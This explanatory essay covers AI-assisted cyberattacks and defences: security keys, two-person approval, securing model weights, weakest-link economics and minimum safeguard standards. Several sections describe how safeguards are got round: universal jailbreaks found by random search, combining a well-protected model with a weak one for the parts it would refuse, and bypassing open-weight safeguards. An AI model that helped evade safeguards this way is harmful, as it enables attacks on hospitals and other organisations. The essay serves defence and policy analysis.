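Most real attacks with AI still use simple methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, but said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Over the summer, models from several companies had reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. For most organisations, fixing ordinary weaknesses is probably still worth more than preparing for an attacker who invents new techniques.

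### Protection that allows for mistakes

Since training leaves so many employees open to deception, some of the best protections make the employee's mistake harmless. Phishing-resistant login is the clearest example. It replaces passwords and one-time codes with a cryptographic key on the user's phone, computer or a small physical device:

1. When the user registers with a website, the device creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
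2. At each login, the website sends a random number, and the browser adds the address of the site the user is really visiting.
3. The device signs both with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

If the user is on a convincing fake site, the browser still gives the device the fake site's address. The device has no key for that address, so the user has nothing to give away. The chance of stealing a login this way is practically zero, however many employees the attacker tries.

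The internet company Cloudflare described a real test of this in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). Attackers sent text messages to at least 76 employees, and three typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers still couldn't log in, because every employee also needed a physical security key. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since it made such keys compulsory in early 2017. These are the companies' own reports, not controlled experiments, but the contrast with the gain of 1.7 percentage points from training is large.

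Security keys don't stop an employee from opening a malicious file, and they don't help if an attacker takes over a session after the user has logged in. A company can also undo the protection by letting people fall back on a password, or by giving a new key to anyone who gives the help desk a plausible story, because attackers will try those routes instead.

Separating networks limits what one stolen account can reach. If office accounts can't open the research systems, an intruder who has fooled someone in sales needs at least one more step, which creates another chance of detection. The Zero Energy result shows that separation is no guarantee, since the two newer models compromised all three systems in every completed run. Separation still adds work for the intruder and chances to raise an alarm, but the simulated company had nobody to respond to one.

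A company can require two people to approve its most dangerous actions. How much this helps depends on how many people can give approval. Suppose an attacker tries to deceive everyone who can approve a transfer and has an independent 1% chance of succeeding with each. If 20 people can approve it and one approval is enough, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. If two approvals are needed, this falls to 1.7%. But if any two of 1,000 employees could approve the transfer, the attacker would almost certainly deceive at least two.

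The two approvals also have to be independent, for the same reason that two filters do. A second approver adds little protection if both see the same false information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit even though several people had to sign the transfer. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the theft to altered code in the web service the signers used, which showed all of them a harmless-looking transaction.

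### Protecting the weights

Model weights need stronger protection than most company data, because a company can cancel stolen passwords but can't take back a copied model.

The most detailed public study is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) from the research organisation RAND, by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and sets out five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the software through which employees use a model so that they can't copy it. RAND also recommends programmes against insider threats, since an employee with legitimate access doesn't have to break in. It concluded that protection against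 the most capable states would require much more investment over the following years.

Anthropic put some of these ideas into practice in 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes a requirement for two people to authorise access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit relies on the weights of a large model taking up far more space than ordinary messages. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabits per second, copying it takes more than nine days. With a 20% chance of detection each day, the thief would go undetected for that long only about 13% of the time. At one megabit per second, the theft would take three months and the chance of going undetected would be practically zero.

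The limit in effect turns one quick step into many slow ones, which helps a defender who is watching. It does nothing against someone who carries the weights out on a disk, so it must be combined with control over who can physically reach the machines. Anthropic designed these measures mainly against sophisticated attackers outside governments, a lower standard than RAND's top level.

### Weakest links and best shots

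Whether a group is only as secure as its weakest member depends on how its members' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two opposite cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). His example of the weakest link is a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the height of the others makes no difference. The best-shot case is like a group of missile batteries defending a city against a single missile. One hit saves everyone, so only the best battery matters.

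Hirshleifer found that people who act in their own interest come closer to doing enough in the weakest-link case. Islanders can't rely on a neighbour's high wall, because it protects nobody if their own is low. In the best-shot case, everyone is tempted to leave the work to someone else.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) extended the analysis to computer systems, allowing for members with different costs and different amounts to lose. It also covered the case of total effort, in which everyone's contributions add up. A made-up example with two companies shows who does too little. Company A loses 100 if a shared system fails, and company B loses 5. Each unit of effort costs the company that makes it 1, and the chance of failure is e^(−X), where X is the combined effort. A company deciding alone would add effort until one more unit saved less than it cost. A would stop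 when the chance of failure reached 1%, and B when it reached 20%.

| How the efforts combine | X | Who makes the effort | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | the sum of both | A alone | 1% |
| Best shot | the larger of the two | A alone | 1% |
| Weakest link | the smaller of the two | both, at B's level | 20% |

In the first two cases, B contributes nothing and relies on A. In the weakest-link case, B has less to lose and sets the level for both. A would like to do more, but any effort beyond B's is wasted. They can expect 20% at most, because if each believed the other would do less, neither would have a reason to exceed that lower level.

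The best outcome for the two companies together is a failure rate of about 1.9%. Each would have to spend about 2.4 more to bring the rate down from 20% to that level. This would save A about 18 but B only about 0.9, so B would refuse unless A paid for part of B's extra spending or a rule required it. Varian's model also implies that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it adds members, because it becomes more likely that one of them has little to lose.

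The PHP flaws involved both kinds of effort. Finding a flaw is a best-shot problem, because one good audit is enough and one fix works for everyone. Researchers found these flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. But each website's operator has to install the fix, and sites stay exposed until that happens. An attacker who is willing to break into any website will look for the unpatched ones. If an unpatched site holds other companies' data, the security of that data also depends on the site's weakest point.

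### Attackers who choose among models

The AI industry resembles Hirshleifer's island in that, if several models can do the same harmful job, an attacker will use the one with the weakest protection. In FAR.AI's tests, described earlier, a random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58 on average but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Making the other two ten times harder to break would make no difference to an attacker who could use any of the three.

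But Hirshleifer's hopeful result doesn't apply to AI companies. A citizen who builds a low wall gets flooded, whereas an AI company with weak safeguards bears only a small part of the damage if someone uses its model to attack a hospital. In Varian's terms, every company has less to lose than society does, and some have very little. If a company improves its safeguards, attackers may also just switch to a competitor's model, in which case the company pays the full cost of the improvement and the public gains little.

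Attackers can also combine models. The hacker who targeted 1,200 websites used agents powered by both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combining two models can work better than using either alone. The attacker uses a strong, well-protected model for the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weak, poorly protected model for the parts that the strong one would refuse. So two models that each look safe in a test can be unsafe together, and the industry can be less secure than any single model in it.

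The comparison with the island also fails when the job is difficult, which is more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, while the two Astra models always did. An attacker who needs that level of skill can't switch to an older or smaller model, however weak its safeguards. The weakest link is then the least protected of the few models that are good enough, so strong safeguards on those few make a real difference. They make much less difference to the simple attacks the NCSC has seen, which rely on known weaknesses and could use many different models.

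An attacker who acts on impulse will probably ask the chatbot they already use rather than look for the least protected one. Against such attackers, each company's safeguards help even if another company's are weak, and the share of users on well-protected models matters more than the weakest model on the market.

### What a minimum standard can do

The usual remedy for a weakest link is a minimum standard that applies to everyone. If every hosted model had to be as hard to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test as the strongest two, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search would rise from $58 to more than $14,200. Spending the same effort on only the strongest models would leave the cost at $58. No company wants to be the first to pay for stronger safeguards, and a standard also solves this problem by making its competitors pay too.

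Varian's analysis gives another reason to set a standard of care. Making companies pay for any damage is not enough in general. If one company expects the others to keep their defences low, raising its own won't prevent the damage, so it has no reason to spend the money. A rule that holds a company liable only if its defences fall below a set level gives it a reason to reach that level whatever the others do.

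The hardest limit comes from open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, cost much less to run, and have safeguards that users can easily bypass. The gap was six to ten months in 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which cautions that its analysis can't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, a standard that covers only hosted models protects against a given cyber ability for only about half a year. That delay is useful if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the newest models can find.

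Some attackers will also get around the rules for hosted models. The NCSC says that attackers use cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI models. A reseller hides the real customer from the developer, which weakens identity checks and account bans even at a company that follows every rule. Attackers could also use providers in countries that don't adopt the standard, so a standard that few countries adopt may mostly move attackers elsewhere.

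A standard is also only as good as the checks on whether companies meet it. If the allegation about Delve is true, a security credential that should have reassured customers was worthless, and the damage spread through at least two other companies. A fixed test of known jailbreaks has a similar weakness, because companies can prepare for it and still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Regulators can reduce this problem by having outside experts attack the systems and changing the tests often, but that costs more than checking documents.

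The right standard also depends on what a model can do. If small companies with harmless models had to meet the same requirements as the developers of GPT-6.2 Astra, many would face large costs with almost no benefit to the public. Tying the requirements to measured abilities would place the costs on the developers of dangerous models. Open-weight models above the ability threshold would have to meet the requirements before release.
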